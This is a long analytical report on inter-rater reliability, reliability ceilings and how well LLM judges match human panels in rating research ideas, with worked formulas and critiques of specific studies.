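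**Slips** are accidents, such as skimming a paragraph, misreading the brief or scoring the last twenty ideas while tired. They should differ from rater to rater and from day to day. They probably aren't the main cause of disagreement, because the Duke researchers agreed with themselves (0.59 to 0.74) much more than the Norwegian reviewers agreed with each other (0.18 to 0.29). The comparison is loose, because the materials differed and the first figure was calculated in a way that makes agreement look higher, but the gap is large. If slips are independent, averaging four raters cuts the variance they cause to a quarter of what it is for one rater.

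**Missing knowledge** means one rater knows something relevant that the others don't. In some of the split NeurIPS decisions, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Raters of hackathon projects also have to know what already existed when the team built the project.

Averaging can make this worse. Suppose four raters give an idea a 6, and a fifth gives it a 1 because she knows that it has already failed. The average is 5.0. If ten more raters who don't know about the failure also give it a 6, the average rises to 5.7. The larger panel's average seems more reliable but is less accurate. The raters need to share what they know, and averaging their scores doesn't do that. Discussion might, although in Carnes and Pier's panels it produced agreement without any visible gain in accuracy.

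**Different forecasts** arise when raters have the same facts but disagree about whether a method will work, or whether anyone will want it if it does. This may be why Forscher and colleagues found that a proposal's significance was the hardest criterion to rate reliably, needing 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. The most reliable criterion was the investigator, perhaps because raters can count past grants and publications. Counting them gives consistent ratings, but it doesn't necessarily identify the best science.

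Averaging forecasts usually improves accuracy, unless the raters all share a mistake, perhaps from reading the same exaggerated article. But it hides how uncertain the forecasts are. An idea with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7 has the same average as one with four 4s, but a team looking for one outstanding idea should probably be more interested in the first.

**Different values** can lead people to rank ideas differently even when they agree about everything else. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* notes that reviewers give different weights to originality, feasibility, track record and impact even when they follow the same guidelines. For example, two raters might agree that idea X deserves 7 for originality and 2 for feasibility, and that idea Y deserves 3 and 6. If one rater puts 80% of the weight on originality and the other puts 80% on feasibility, the first will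 rank X higher and the second will rank Y higher.

| | Idea X | Idea Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rater who favors originality | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Rater who favors feasibility | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Each rater has a clear favorite, but their average scores are tied. Averaging can cancel out mistakes, but neither rater has made one. A third rater would break the tie based on their own priorities, and a very large panel would only give a more precise measure of what this kind of rater tends to prefer. Separate scores for originality and feasibility would show that the two raters agree on how original and feasible each idea is and disagree only on which quality matters more.

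**Different use of the scale** means that raters with the same opinion give different scores. Pier and colleagues found no agreement in how reviewers converted an application's strengths and weaknesses into a score. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes one of the team as saying that individual reviewers were nevertheless consistent with themselves. Some of the disagreement may reflect how serious the weaknesses were rather than how reviewers used the scale, because a count of weaknesses treats a small omission and a fatal flaw as equal.

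Raters' overall generosity or harshness seems to matter less than one might expect. It accounted for 9% of the variation at NeurIPS in 2014, and Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that removing it would reduce disagreement among the Norwegian reviewers by about 1.5%. It still affects a small panel's average somewhat when different people rate different ideas. Averaging also gives extra influence to raters who spread their scores out. If one rater uses the full range from 1 to 7 and another gives only 4s and 5s, the combined ranking will mostly follow the first. Converting each person's scores to ranks before averaging fixes this, provided everyone rated the same ideas.

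## How well can any judge score against a panel that disagrees?

Even a judge that knew the exact worth of every idea wouldn't match a panel's average perfectly, because averaging a few raters leaves some of their noise in place. Whether a correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 is poor therefore depends on what a perfect judge could expect against the same panel. Psychologists worked out how to calculate this for scores early in the twentieth century, and a few lines of algebra give the answer for choices between two ideas. Both calculations rest on assumptions about how people make mistakes, and those assumptions can fail badly when people rate ideas.

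### The ceiling for scores

The standard model splits each rating into two parts:

rating = true value + noise

Here, an idea's "true value" is the average score it would get from an endless supply of similar raters, even if all those raters are wrong about it. Noise is the difference between one rater's score and the true value. The model assumes that noise averages zero, is unrelated to the true value, and is independent from one rater to the next.

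Suppose the ideas' true values have a variance of 3 and the noise in one person's ratings has a variance of 7. One rater's reliability is then 3/10, or 0.30. If three people rate every idea, averaging cuts the noise variance to 7/3, or 2.33, and the reliability of the panel average is 3/5.33, or 0.56.

Now give the same ideas to a perfect judge, whose scores are the true values. A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance here is 3, since the panel's noise is unrelated to the judge's scores, and the standard deviations are √3 and √5.33. The correlation is 3/(√3 × √5.33), which comes to 0.75. In general:

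ceiling = √(reliability of the panel average)

The ceiling on a judge's expected score is the square root of the panel's reliability, and the root is easy to forget. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), which compares models with human ratings of phrases such as "broad shoulders", calls the reliability itself the ceiling in one sentence, though its formula correctly takes the root. The paper also notes that a model can score above the ceiling by luck, because the ceiling is a perfect judge's average score.

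An imperfect judge loses the same proportion of its score. This is Spearman's attenuation formula:

observed correlation = correlation with the true values × √(reliability of the panel average)

Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling therefore estimates how well the judge tracks the true values. The full formula also multiplies by the square root of the judge's own reliability. Leaving that factor out makes sense when measuring how well a judge works in practice, because anyone who uses the judge also gets its noise.

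A noisy panel can still show which of two judges is better, because it reduces every judge's expected correlation by the same proportion. In the example, judges with true correlations of 0.80 and 0.60 would have expected correlations of 0.60 and 0.45 with the panel. Telling them apart requires enough ideas, but raising the ceiling requires more raters or more reliable ones, not more ideas.

### What more raters buy

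The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters, where r is the reliability of one:

reliability of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

It follows from dividing the noise variance by k, as above. With r = 0.30 and three raters, it gives 0.90/1.60, or 0.56 again. Taking square roots gives the ceilings:

| Reliability of one rater | 1 rater | 3 raters | 10 raters | 30 raters |
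|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The top row roughly matches the NIH reviewers in Forscher and colleagues' study. A perfect judge could expect a correlation of only 0.45 with a panel of three such reviewers, a score most readers would consider mediocre.

To use the table, a researcher needs to know the panel's reliability, and estimating it requires the individual ratings, not just their averages. One way is to split the raters of each item into two random halves, correlate the halves' averages, and use the Spearman–Brown formula to project the result to the full panel. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) does this for people's ratings of how safe a street looks. Its ceiling is 0.737, which implies that the two halves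 correlated at about 0.37. The tested model's correlation with the average rating was 0.262. Dividing by the ceiling raises that to 0.355, so the model was weak even after correcting for the noise in the ratings.

### One correlation, two very different judges

Shaer and colleagues don't report how reliable their experts were, so correcting GPT-4's correlation of 0.556 from the brainwriting study requires assuming a value. If one expert's reliability was 0.30, the ceiling for three experts is 0.75 and GPT-4's corrected correlation is about 0.74. If it was 0.15, the ceiling is 0.59 and the corrected correlation is about 0.95. GPT-4 would be a middling judge under the first assumption and a nearly perfect one under the second. Both assumptions are plausible given what studies of grant reviewers have found.

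If the experts' reliability were 0.13, GPT-4's corrected correlation with them would be 1. Any lower reliability would put it above 1, which is impossible, so either the assumed reliability would be too low or chance raised the observed correlation. The novices' correlation with the same experts was 0.602, slightly above the 0.59 ceiling for a reliability of 0.15, even though the novices' own ratings were noisy too. The experts' reliability was therefore probably higher than 0.15, which makes it less likely that GPT-4 was nearly perfect, but with 148 ideas the difference could be due to chance.

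Sampling error adds to the problem. The corrected 95% confidence interval for the 0.556 is roughly 0.6 to 0.9, even if one expert's reliability is known to be exactly 0.30.

Lyu and colleagues did report their panel's reliability, which makes their study much easier to interpret. It was 0.45 for a single trained rater and 0.71 for the average of all three, so the highest correlation a judge could expect with that average was 0.84. Correcting for the panel's unreliability raises the six models' combined correlation from 0.50 to 0.59, and that of the best single model, GPT-4.1 mini, from 0.52 to 0.62. Each model rated every idea five times, so random variation in the models' scores can't explain much of the remaining disagreement between the models and the raters.

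A judge with low correlations can also look better after the correction. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), LLM judges correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average of three human annotators, whose agreement on one criterion was 0.09. If 0.09 is close to one annotator's reliability, even a perfect judge would correlate at only about 0.48 with the average on that criterion.

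### Human agreement is not the ceiling

A judge can agree with people more than people agree with each other, because two people's ratings both contain noise, while a noiseless judge's comparison with a person is affected only by that person's noise. Researchers often assume that this is impossible. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how advertising a model's abilities affects its users, treats agreement among three annotators as the "ceiling" for a model that classified users' messages.

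Under the model above, two raters' scores have an expected correlation of r, the reliability of one rater. A perfect judge's scores correlate with one rater's at √r, which is higher. If r = 0.30, raters correlate with each other at 0.30 and with a perfect judge at 0.55. In that case, any judge whose correlation with the true values exceeds 0.55 will agree with the raters more than the raters agree with each other.

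In the same advertising study, GPT-5 scored the work that users produced. Its scores had a correlation of 0.301 with those of individual human raters, whose scores had a correlation of 0.298 with each other. These figures imply that GPT-5's correlation with the true values was about 0.55, the same as one ordinary rater's. A perfect judge would have reached a correlation of about 0.55 with each individual rater, so GPT-5 was well below the maximum.

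Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test whether agreement between annotators limits how well a model can score. Two simulated annotators gave yes-or-no labels using the same rule, with a lot of randomness. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their labels had a kappa of about 0.35 with the annotators, compared with 0.16 between the annotators themselves. The model had learned which label was more likely for each item and always gave that one. When Richie and colleagues hid some of the information that the annotators used, the model's advantage shrank and sometimes disappeared. They also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems, across six papers, that had scored higher than human agreement.

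A judge can therefore be compared with both the ceiling and a held-out rater's correlation with the average of the other raters, which should be about √(r × reliability of the average). *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) had 80 people's fluency ratings for 140 speech samples, enough to measure both. One person's reliability was 0.371, but the average of all 80 had a reliability of 0.979. A single rater's correlation with the group was 0.62, close to the 0.60 that the formula predicts, and the ceiling was 0.99. A judge with a correlation of 0.65 would have beaten the typical person but still been far below the ceiling.

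### Choosing between two ideas

For pairs, let the consensus choice be the idea that most people of a given kind would pick. Each person picks it with probability p, the judge picks it with probability q, and everyone's mistakes are independent. Two people agree if both pick the consensus choice or both miss it:

agreement between two people = p² + (1 − p)²

The judge agrees with a person in the same two ways:

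agreement between judge and person = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Subtracting the rate at which two people agree from the rate at which the judge agrees with a person gives (2p − 1)(q − p). If p is above one half, this is positive whenever q is greater than p. A judge therefore only has to be somewhat better than one person at finding the consensus choice to beat human agreement.

| p | Two people agree | Judge with q = 0.80 agrees with a person | Perfect judge agrees with a person |
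|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 52% | 56% | 60% |
| 0.70 | 58% | 62% | 70% |
| 0.80 | 68% | 68% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 74% | 90% |

A perfect judge agrees with a person as often as that person picks the consensus choice. If that rate is p, the judge's ceiling is p. At p = 0.50, every judge scores 50% regardless of ability, so comparing judges with individual raters can't distinguish a perfect judge from a coin flip, however many pairs the researcher collects. Near 0.50, the differences are small. At p = 0.60, a perfect judge scores only ten percentage points higher than a coin flip.

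Researchers have long used agreement to estimate accuracy they can't measure directly. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) traces the approach to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene, which uses several people's labels for the same items to infer both the right labels and each person's pattern of errors. The version here is much cruder because it assumes the same p for everyone on every pair, but it needs only two published percentages.

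### Fifty experts and ten pairs of reports

*The Alien Space of Science* reports two such percentages. Experts agreed with one another 58% of the time, which gives p = 0.70, because 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58. The judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, so 0.70q + 0.30(1 − q) = 0.68, which gives q = 0.95. A perfect judge would have scored 70%, so on these numbers GPT-5.5 came close to the highest score this test allowed.

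The confidence interval is too wide to give that result much support. If the judge's true agreement with the experts is 54%, the bottom of the interval, then q is 0.60, which is worse than a typical expert. The top of the interval, 80%, is higher than the model allows for any judge, so q could be as high as 1. Each percentage point of agreement changes q by 0.025, so ten pairs are too few to estimate q precisely. Estimating it to within 0.1 would take roughly a hundred pairs, even if we knew p exactly.

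We don't know p exactly either. If the experts' true agreement rate was 62%, q falls to 0.87, and if it was 55%, q is above 1.

The judge also matched the majority of the five experts on eight of the ten pairs, but this adds little evidence about its accuracy. With p = 0.70, a majority of five picks the consensus choice 84% of the time, so even a perfect judge would match the majority on only 8.4 of the ten pairs on average. A judge no better than a single expert would match it on eight or more pairs nearly a quarter of the time.

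Only two patterns of votes fit all the published figures. In one, the experts were unanimous on one pair, split 4–1 on six and split 3–2 on three. In the other, they were unanimous on three pairs and split 3–2 on the other seven, which is the closest split possible with five voters. In both patterns, the judge never went against a unanimous panel. But in the second, only the three unanimous pairs give any evidence that the experts shared a view.

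*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) offers a more cautious test of whether a model beats the average person. It proves that, under certain assumptions, people's average accuracy is at most the square root of their agreement rate, and a model's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the majority. The strict version of the first bound counts each person as agreeing with themselves, which makes it 0.81 for the five people here. The judge matched 80% of the majorities, so it narrowly fails, even before allowing for the sample of only ten pairs. It would pass under the approximation meant for large panels, which puts the bound at 0.76, the square root of 0.58.

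The study also used research reports, which describe completed experiments, rather than bare ideas. *The Alien Space of Science* uses the result to support LLM judging more widely, including a tournament in which GPT-5.5 compared short idea descriptions for "coherent originality". Nobody tested the judge against people on that task. In the tournament, Gemini's ideas won 54.4% of their matches and Claude's won 48.9%. But when ten human raters scored 40 idea descriptions, they preferred Claude's ideas to Gemini's, by 4.03 to 3.68 out of 5. These results may not conflict, because the human score covered feasibility and promise as well as novelty, and there were only ten ideas from each source. Each idea also got only one human review, so there is no way to calculate the raters' reliability or correct for it.

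### When the judge and the raters make the same mistake

These calculations all assume that the judge and the raters make independent mistakes. If they share a mistake, their agreement rises and the judge seems more skilled than it is.

Suppose that in 60 of 100 pairs of reports, the better report is also the more polished one, and in the other 40, the worse report is more polished. The experts choose the polished report 70% of the time and the judge chooses it 95% of the time, and neither responds to anything else. Two experts will then agree 58% of the time, and the judge will agree with an expert 68% of the time. These are the same figures as in *The Alien Space of Science*, and they give the same estimates of p = 0.70 and q = 0.95. Yet the judge picks the better report only 59% of the time, and the experts pick it 54% of the time. The model correctly estimates how often the judge and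 the experts pick the consensus choice, but that choice is the more polished report, which is the worse one in 40 of the pairs.

Scores have the same problem. Suppose quality and polish are uncorrelated and each contribute a variance of 2 to a panel's average score, while noise contributes a variance of 1. A judge that perfectly measured only quality would have a correlation of √(2/5), or 0.63, with the panel average, and so would one that perfectly measured only polish. The panel's reliability would still be fairly high, at 0.80, because raters who share a taste for polish agree with one another. Adding raters would raise the reliability, but the two judges' correlations with the panel average would remain equal.

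Such a mistake would violate an assumption that Xu and colleagues state for their method. With two options, they assume that when the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to be right as wrong. The assumption held when they checked it on two tasks with known answers, in which people and models identified the most common color or shape in an image. They recommend collecting a few true answers wherever possible before relying on the method, but true answers are rarely available for ideas.

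People can also share a leaning that the judge lacks, which makes the judge look worse. Lyu and colleagues asked 1,195 people to rate the creativity of products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Some people read only a description of the product, while others also read a sentence about its social or market context. The extra sentence raised people's ratings by 0.18 points on average, and by 0.33 points when it described how fashionable the product was. The six models' ratings hardly changed. The attenuation formula would count those extra points as part of the products' true value, because most raters would add them. Whether the models' ratings are wrong depends on what the ratings are for. An investor may well care whether a product is fashionable, but a reviewer of early research ideas probably should not.

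Discussion before scoring can mislead in the same way. If we calculated the ceiling from the agreement within one of Carnes and Pier's NIH panels after discussion, we would be treating a consensus particular to that panel as the truth.

### When the panel is split into two camps

The model also assumes that disagreement is noise around a single shared view. Sometimes there are two views. Suppose two raters want bold ideas, two want safe ones, and they all score four ideas from 1 to 7:

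| Idea | Raters who want bold ideas | Raters who want safe ideas | Panel average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Safe | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Compromise | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Weak | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The panel average ranks the compromise first, although no individual rater does. A judge that gave the same scores as the average would have a correlation of 1.0 with that average. Its correlation with each individual rater would be 0.46, compared with −0.58 between raters from opposite camps. It would be an excellent judge by every usual test, but its top choice would be neither the best bold idea nor the best safe idea for a team that wanted one of those. A team that needed everyone's support might be happy with the compromise.

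Richie and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. When they gave the two annotators different thresholds for saying yes, the model learned a threshold in between, which was closer to each annotator's threshold than those two were to each other. The further apart the annotators' thresholds were, the more the model's agreement with the annotators exceeded their agreement with each other.

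The formulas for scores treat all of this disagreement as noise. For the four raters above, the estimated reliability of the panel average is only 0.05, which implies a ceiling of 0.23, even though none of them scored carelessly and raters in the same camp agree perfectly.

Pairwise comparisons can also hide opposing camps of raters. If 70% of people always prefer the safer report and 30% always prefer the bolder one, two people chosen at random will agree 58% of the time, the same rate as if everyone shared a preference but chose against it 30% of the time. With camps like these, a judge with q = 0.95 would side with the larger camp almost every time. At p = 0.50, two equal camps with firm opinions produce the same numbers as raters who are all guessing.

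Asking people to judge the same pair again can separate the two explanations. Someone who misses the consensus choice at random 30% of the time will repeat their own verdict only 58% of the time, while someone with a firm preference will repeat it nearly always. Hashimoto, Bernstein and their co-authors developed "disagreement deconvolution", which uses how consistently people repeat their own judgments to separate stable opinions from noise. They designed it for labels on things like toxic comments and misinformation, but the logic applies equally to ideas. In *The Alien Space of Science*, each expert judged one pair once, so the data can't show whether the 42% of disagreements came from careless reading or from different views of what makes research good.

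## Do language models agree with people as well as people agree with each other?

Published studies give opposite answers. In one, the best model agreed with reviewers slightly less than reviewers agreed with each other. In another, two models matched people about 20 percentage points more often than two people matched each other. Much of the difference comes from how researchers count ties, which ideas they choose, and whether they compare a model with one person or with an average.

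### A test on research ideas in 2024

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran an early large test in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP). Forty-nine wrote one research idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, with some doing both. A language model rewrote all the human and AI-generated ideas in the same style. The reviewers then scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing which were which, and each idea got two to four reviews.

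To measure agreement between people, Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two random halves. They used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how well the other half's scores separated those two groups. The reviewers averaged 56.1% over 20 random splits, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers reached 66.0% at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% at ICLR 2024, both machine learning conferences.

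The test for the models was slightly different, because it used the average of all of an idea's reviews, not half of them, to decide which ideas were in the top and bottom quarters. GPT-4o got 50.0% when it scored ideas one at a time and 45.0% when it compared pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 51.7% and 53.3%. An automated reviewer from a project called the AI Scientist got 43.3%. Averaging all the reviews reduces noise, so the models had an easier test, but they still did worse than people.

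The models didn't do clearly worse than the reviewers, though. The five percentages are all consistent with a test set of 60 ideas, and in a set that size, the gap between Claude's 53.3% and the reviewers' 56.1% is less than two ideas. The 95% confidence interval for Claude runs from 41% to 65%, so Claude could have been better than a typical reviewer or no better than chance.

The reviewers' 56.1% also implies a rough ceiling on how well any judge could match their average score. If scores follow a bell curve, 56.1% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12 between the two halves. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of the full average is then about 0.21. A perfect judge's scores would have a correlation of only 0.46 with that average, and it would sort about 74% of the ideas correctly. A judge that got 60% would therefore beat the reviewers' 56.1% but fall well short of a perfect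 judge's 74%.

Si and colleagues warned against reading too much into a model judge that agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. A model may be more consistent than people because it relies on a superficial feature that correlates with quality. Replacing people with such a model would be "trading variance for bias", where variance is what this report calls noise.

They also had evidence that a person was better than Claude at choosing ideas reviewers liked, a task closer to how people use a judge. Their system generated thousands of rough ideas and had Claude rank them. Reviewers scored Claude's top 49 ideas and another 49 that the paper's first author chose by hand from the system's ideas. Averaged by idea, the overall score was 4.83 for Claude's choices and 5.32 for the author's. The two sets shared 17 ideas, so among the other 32 in each, the author's choices must have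 scored about 0.75 points higher. With so few ideas, the true difference could be roughly 0.1 to 1.4 points. The author was also only one person, who may have shared the reviewers' tastes, including any mistaken ones.

### How ties change the answer

The figures in which models beat people by 20 points come from *Distill, Debate, Discover* by Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026). They built InsightAgents, a system in which several AI agents debate and revise a research proposal. To check their LLM judges, they asked two NLP researchers to rank proposals on ten topics. Each topic had four proposals, one from InsightAgents and three from rival systems. The researchers ranked them once for each of five criteria, with ties allowed. This gave 150 comparisons between InsightAgents and a rival, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same comparisons.

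| Who is compared | Same verdict | One tie, one preference | Opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two people | 44.0% | 46.0% | 10.0% |
| People and GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.7% | 26.3% | 10.0% |
| People and Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.0% | 27.7% | 7.3% |
| The two models | 82.0% | 11.3% | 6.7% |

The models agreed with the human raters much more often than the raters agreed with each other, if only identical verdicts count as agreement. The difference nearly disappears when only opposite preferences count as disagreement, since the raters then agreed with each other 90% of the time and the models agreed with them 90–93% of the time.

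Much of this came from one of the two researchers, who declared ties in 30–83% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, while the other researcher and both models did so in at most 17%. That researcher is in the only human–human pairing but in just half of the human–model pairings, so the extra ties lower agreement between people more. On clarity, the two researchers gave the same verdict only 20% of the time, but they never preferred opposite proposals.

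Counting only opposite preferences is also flawed, because a judge that called everything a tie would never disagree with anyone. A compromise is to count only comparisons in which both judges chose a winner. The published percentages imply that agreement on those was at most 81% between the two people and at most 86–90% between models and people. These are upper limits because some of the identical verdicts were ties. With only ten topics, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

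*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) excludes ties. It reports that GPT-5.1 matched two human annotators 72.4% of the time on originality, and that SciJudge-30B matched them 76.7% of the time on likely citation impact. These figures are higher than Ma and colleagues' 64–65%, but excluding ties removes the close calls, which are the hardest cases to agree on.

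### Originality, clarity and feasibility

Agreement also depends on the criterion. In *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2024) had six experts and a panel of ten language models score 22 short ideas about partial differential equations, which describe things like heat flow and moving fluids. Language models had written all the ideas. Ruan and colleagues published each expert's ratings and the models' average ratings, and the correlations and ceilings below come from those.

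| Criterion | Reliability of the experts' average | Ceiling | Correlation between models' and experts' averages | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Clarity | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Feasibility | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

(Ruan and colleagues describe their reliability figures as measuring absolute agreement. Recalculating two of them shows that they are the "consistency" form, which is the right one for a ceiling.)

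Ruan and colleagues see the results as support for LLM judges, particularly on originality and clarity, and recommend caution on feasibility because the experts disagreed about it. The corrected correlations suggest weaker support on clarity. The experts agreed well about which ideas were clear, so noise in their scores can't explain why the models' scores were so different from theirs. On feasibility, the experts' disagreement may account for most of the gap between their scores and the models'.

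But the feasibility result depends almost entirely on one idea, which proposed solving the equations with "quantum-inspired" neural networks. All six experts gave it 5 or less out of 10 for feasibility, and the models also gave it their lowest score. Without that idea, the correlation between models and experts falls from 0.57 to 0.29, and the reliability of the experts' average falls from 0.45 to 0.08. The experts had almost no shared opinion about the feasibility of the other 21 ideas for a judge to match.

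The agreement on originality is more robust, but a few weak ideas account for much of it. The experts and the models ranked the same five ideas lowest, including one that amounted to combining machine learning with existing methods. Without those five, the correlation drops from 0.82 to 0.51. Removing the lowest-scoring items usually lowers a correlation, and the remaining 17 ideas are too few for a precise estimate. Even so, the result resembles that of the brainwriting study, in which GPT-4 was better at identifying the ideas experts rated worst than the ones they rated best.

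The two researchers in Ma and colleagues' study also disagreed most about feasibility, preferring opposite proposals in 17% of comparisons. But the hackathon judges agreed less about novelty than about usefulness, so no criterion seems to be the hardest to judge in every setting. Originality may be easier to judge when some ideas are plainly generic, as several of the 22 were.

### Comparing a model with one person or with an average

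Averaging a panel's scores reduces noise, so a model can look better than it is if researchers compare it with the panel's average but compare people with each other in pairs.

In Lyu and colleagues' study of 1,103 human-written ideas, the models had correlations of 0.41 to 0.52 with the average of three trained raters. Two such raters would have a correlation of about 0.45 with each other, so a fourth rater of the same quality could expect a correlation of √(0.45 × 0.71), or about 0.57, with the average of the other three. The best model, GPT-4.1 mini, came fairly close to that, and the weakest two, at 0.41, were well short of it. The models would seem about as good as a trained rater if they were compared with the 0.45 instead, but that figure is for two individual raters, and the models were correlated with an average.

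*Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) openly makes the uneven comparison. It used a newer LLM judge to score the novelty of 98 ideas from Si and colleagues' study, then compared the judge with the combined human score and the humans with each other in pairs. It describes the result as comparable to another study's, in which people's scores had a correlation of 0.41 with each other and a model's scores had a correlation of 0.42 with people's. A correlation of 0.42 would be as good as a person's if it were measured against one person, but not if it were measured against the average of three people, where one more person could expect about 0.53.

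The comparison in *The Alien Space of Science* is fair in that it measures both the judge's and the experts' agreement with individual experts.

Researchers can also average the judge's scores. In Ruan and colleagues' study, one expert's originality scores would be expected to correlate at about 0.59 with the average of the other five experts' scores. The models' correlation of 0.82 is much higher, but it comes from averaging ten models. Comparing the two figures is reasonable when choosing between one expert and a panel of ten models, but it doesn't show whether a single model judges originality as well as an expert.

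Averaging models doesn't always help. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the average of six models matched the raters slightly less well than the best single model did. The weaker models may have made the average worse, or all six may have differed from the raters in similar ways.

### When only one person rates each idea

The largest surveys can't answer the question directly, because they didn't have a panel score each idea. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that language models had written from the background to each scientist's own paper. In total, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings, covering novelty, feasibility, the probability that the hypothesis was true, and their own willingness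 to adopt it.

Three off-the-shelf models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research (which could search the web), then rated the hypotheses using the same instructions. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any criterion. The models also clustered their scores in the upper middle of the nine-point scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 points. *Is this Idea Novel?* found similar clustering on a five-point scale, where models mostly gave 3s and 4s and avoided calling ideas "not novel".

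Bao and colleagues call this agreement weak, but people often agree with each other no more closely. Their human benchmark was a set of reviews of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences, in which different reviewers favored the same paper in a pair 61.0% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between two reviewers, about the same as the highest correlation any of the three judges reached.

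The judges look much worse when they have to choose between two hypotheses that the same scientist rated differently. Deep Research picked the hypothesis the scientist rated higher 43% of the time for novelty, 41% for feasibility and 55% for probability. Ties may explain the figures below 50%. Bao and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the judge's scores put the two hypotheses in the same order as the scientist's, so a tie would count as wrong. A judge that tied on a quarter of the pairs and was right on 57% of the rest would score 43%. Comparing hypotheses rated by the same scientist also removes differences between papers and fields, which may have raised the earlier correlations.

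Bao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on the scientists' preferences. On pairs kept out of training, the biology version matched the scientist 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The social science version got 64%, 62% and 67%. So the scientists' ratings contained a learnable pattern that the off-the-shelf judges had largely missed.

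All six figures are above the 61% human benchmark, but that benchmark comes from conference reviewers judging entire papers, not scientists rating hypotheses. It is also probably too low for comparison with the survey, where the same scientist rated both hypotheses. At a conference, different reviewers usually score the two papers in a pair, so one harsh reviewer can reverse the result. The highest achievable agreement is also above 61%. If one scientist's ratings were as reliable as one conference reviewer's, a perfect judge would match them about 70% of the time.

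It isn't clear how much of what the model learned was about good science. Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and were more willing to adopt them. A model could learn to predict some of these preferences without getting better at recognizing good ideas.

Gu and Krenn (2024) also have no measure of agreement between people to compare with the model's, because only one person rated each idea. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, a system called SciMuse wrote personalized ideas for collaborations, and 110 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a German research organization, scored 4,451 of them from 1 to 5 for interest. Gu and Krenn showed each idea only to the person it was written for, partly because sharing early ideas with several groups could cause disputes over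 credit.

GPT-4o ranked 2,996 of these ideas by comparing them in pairs. It was given the titles of the rater's recent papers but no ratings. It placed an idea the rater had scored 4 or 5 above a lower-scoring one 67.4% of the time. About 46% of its top five ideas had scored 4 or 5, compared with about 24% of all the ideas it ranked. A small neural network did about as well without reading the ideas, getting 63.2% on the first measure and 49% on the second. Gu and Krenn had trained it on the group leaders' ratings and on statistics about how often the concepts in each idea appeared and were cited in the literature.

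Ratings also tended to fall as the proposed collaborator's field got further from the rater's own. A judge could therefore do better than chance by favoring ideas close to the rater's work. That would help in recommending ideas to a particular person, but less in deciding which ideas a funder should support.

### Better models or easier ideas?

The studies that compare models with people differ in several ways. The human figures for Lyu and colleagues and for Ruan and colleagues are estimates of how well one more rater would match the panel average.

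| Study | People with people | Models with people | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 56.1% | 43.3–53.3% | The models had a less noisy standard |
| Ma and colleagues, same verdict | 44.0% | 63.7–65.0% | One person declared many ties |
| Lyu and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.41–0.52 | People wrote all the ideas |
| Ruan and colleagues, originality | 0.59 | 0.82 | The models' figure averages ten models |
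| Bao and colleagues, trained model | 61.0% | 62–69% | The human figure comes from conference papers |

Ties and averaging are the easiest of these differences to resolve, because anyone with the individual ratings can recalculate the results another way. Researchers can also compare studies one criterion at a time. It is harder to tell whether the newer models are better judges or were just given easier ideas to judge.

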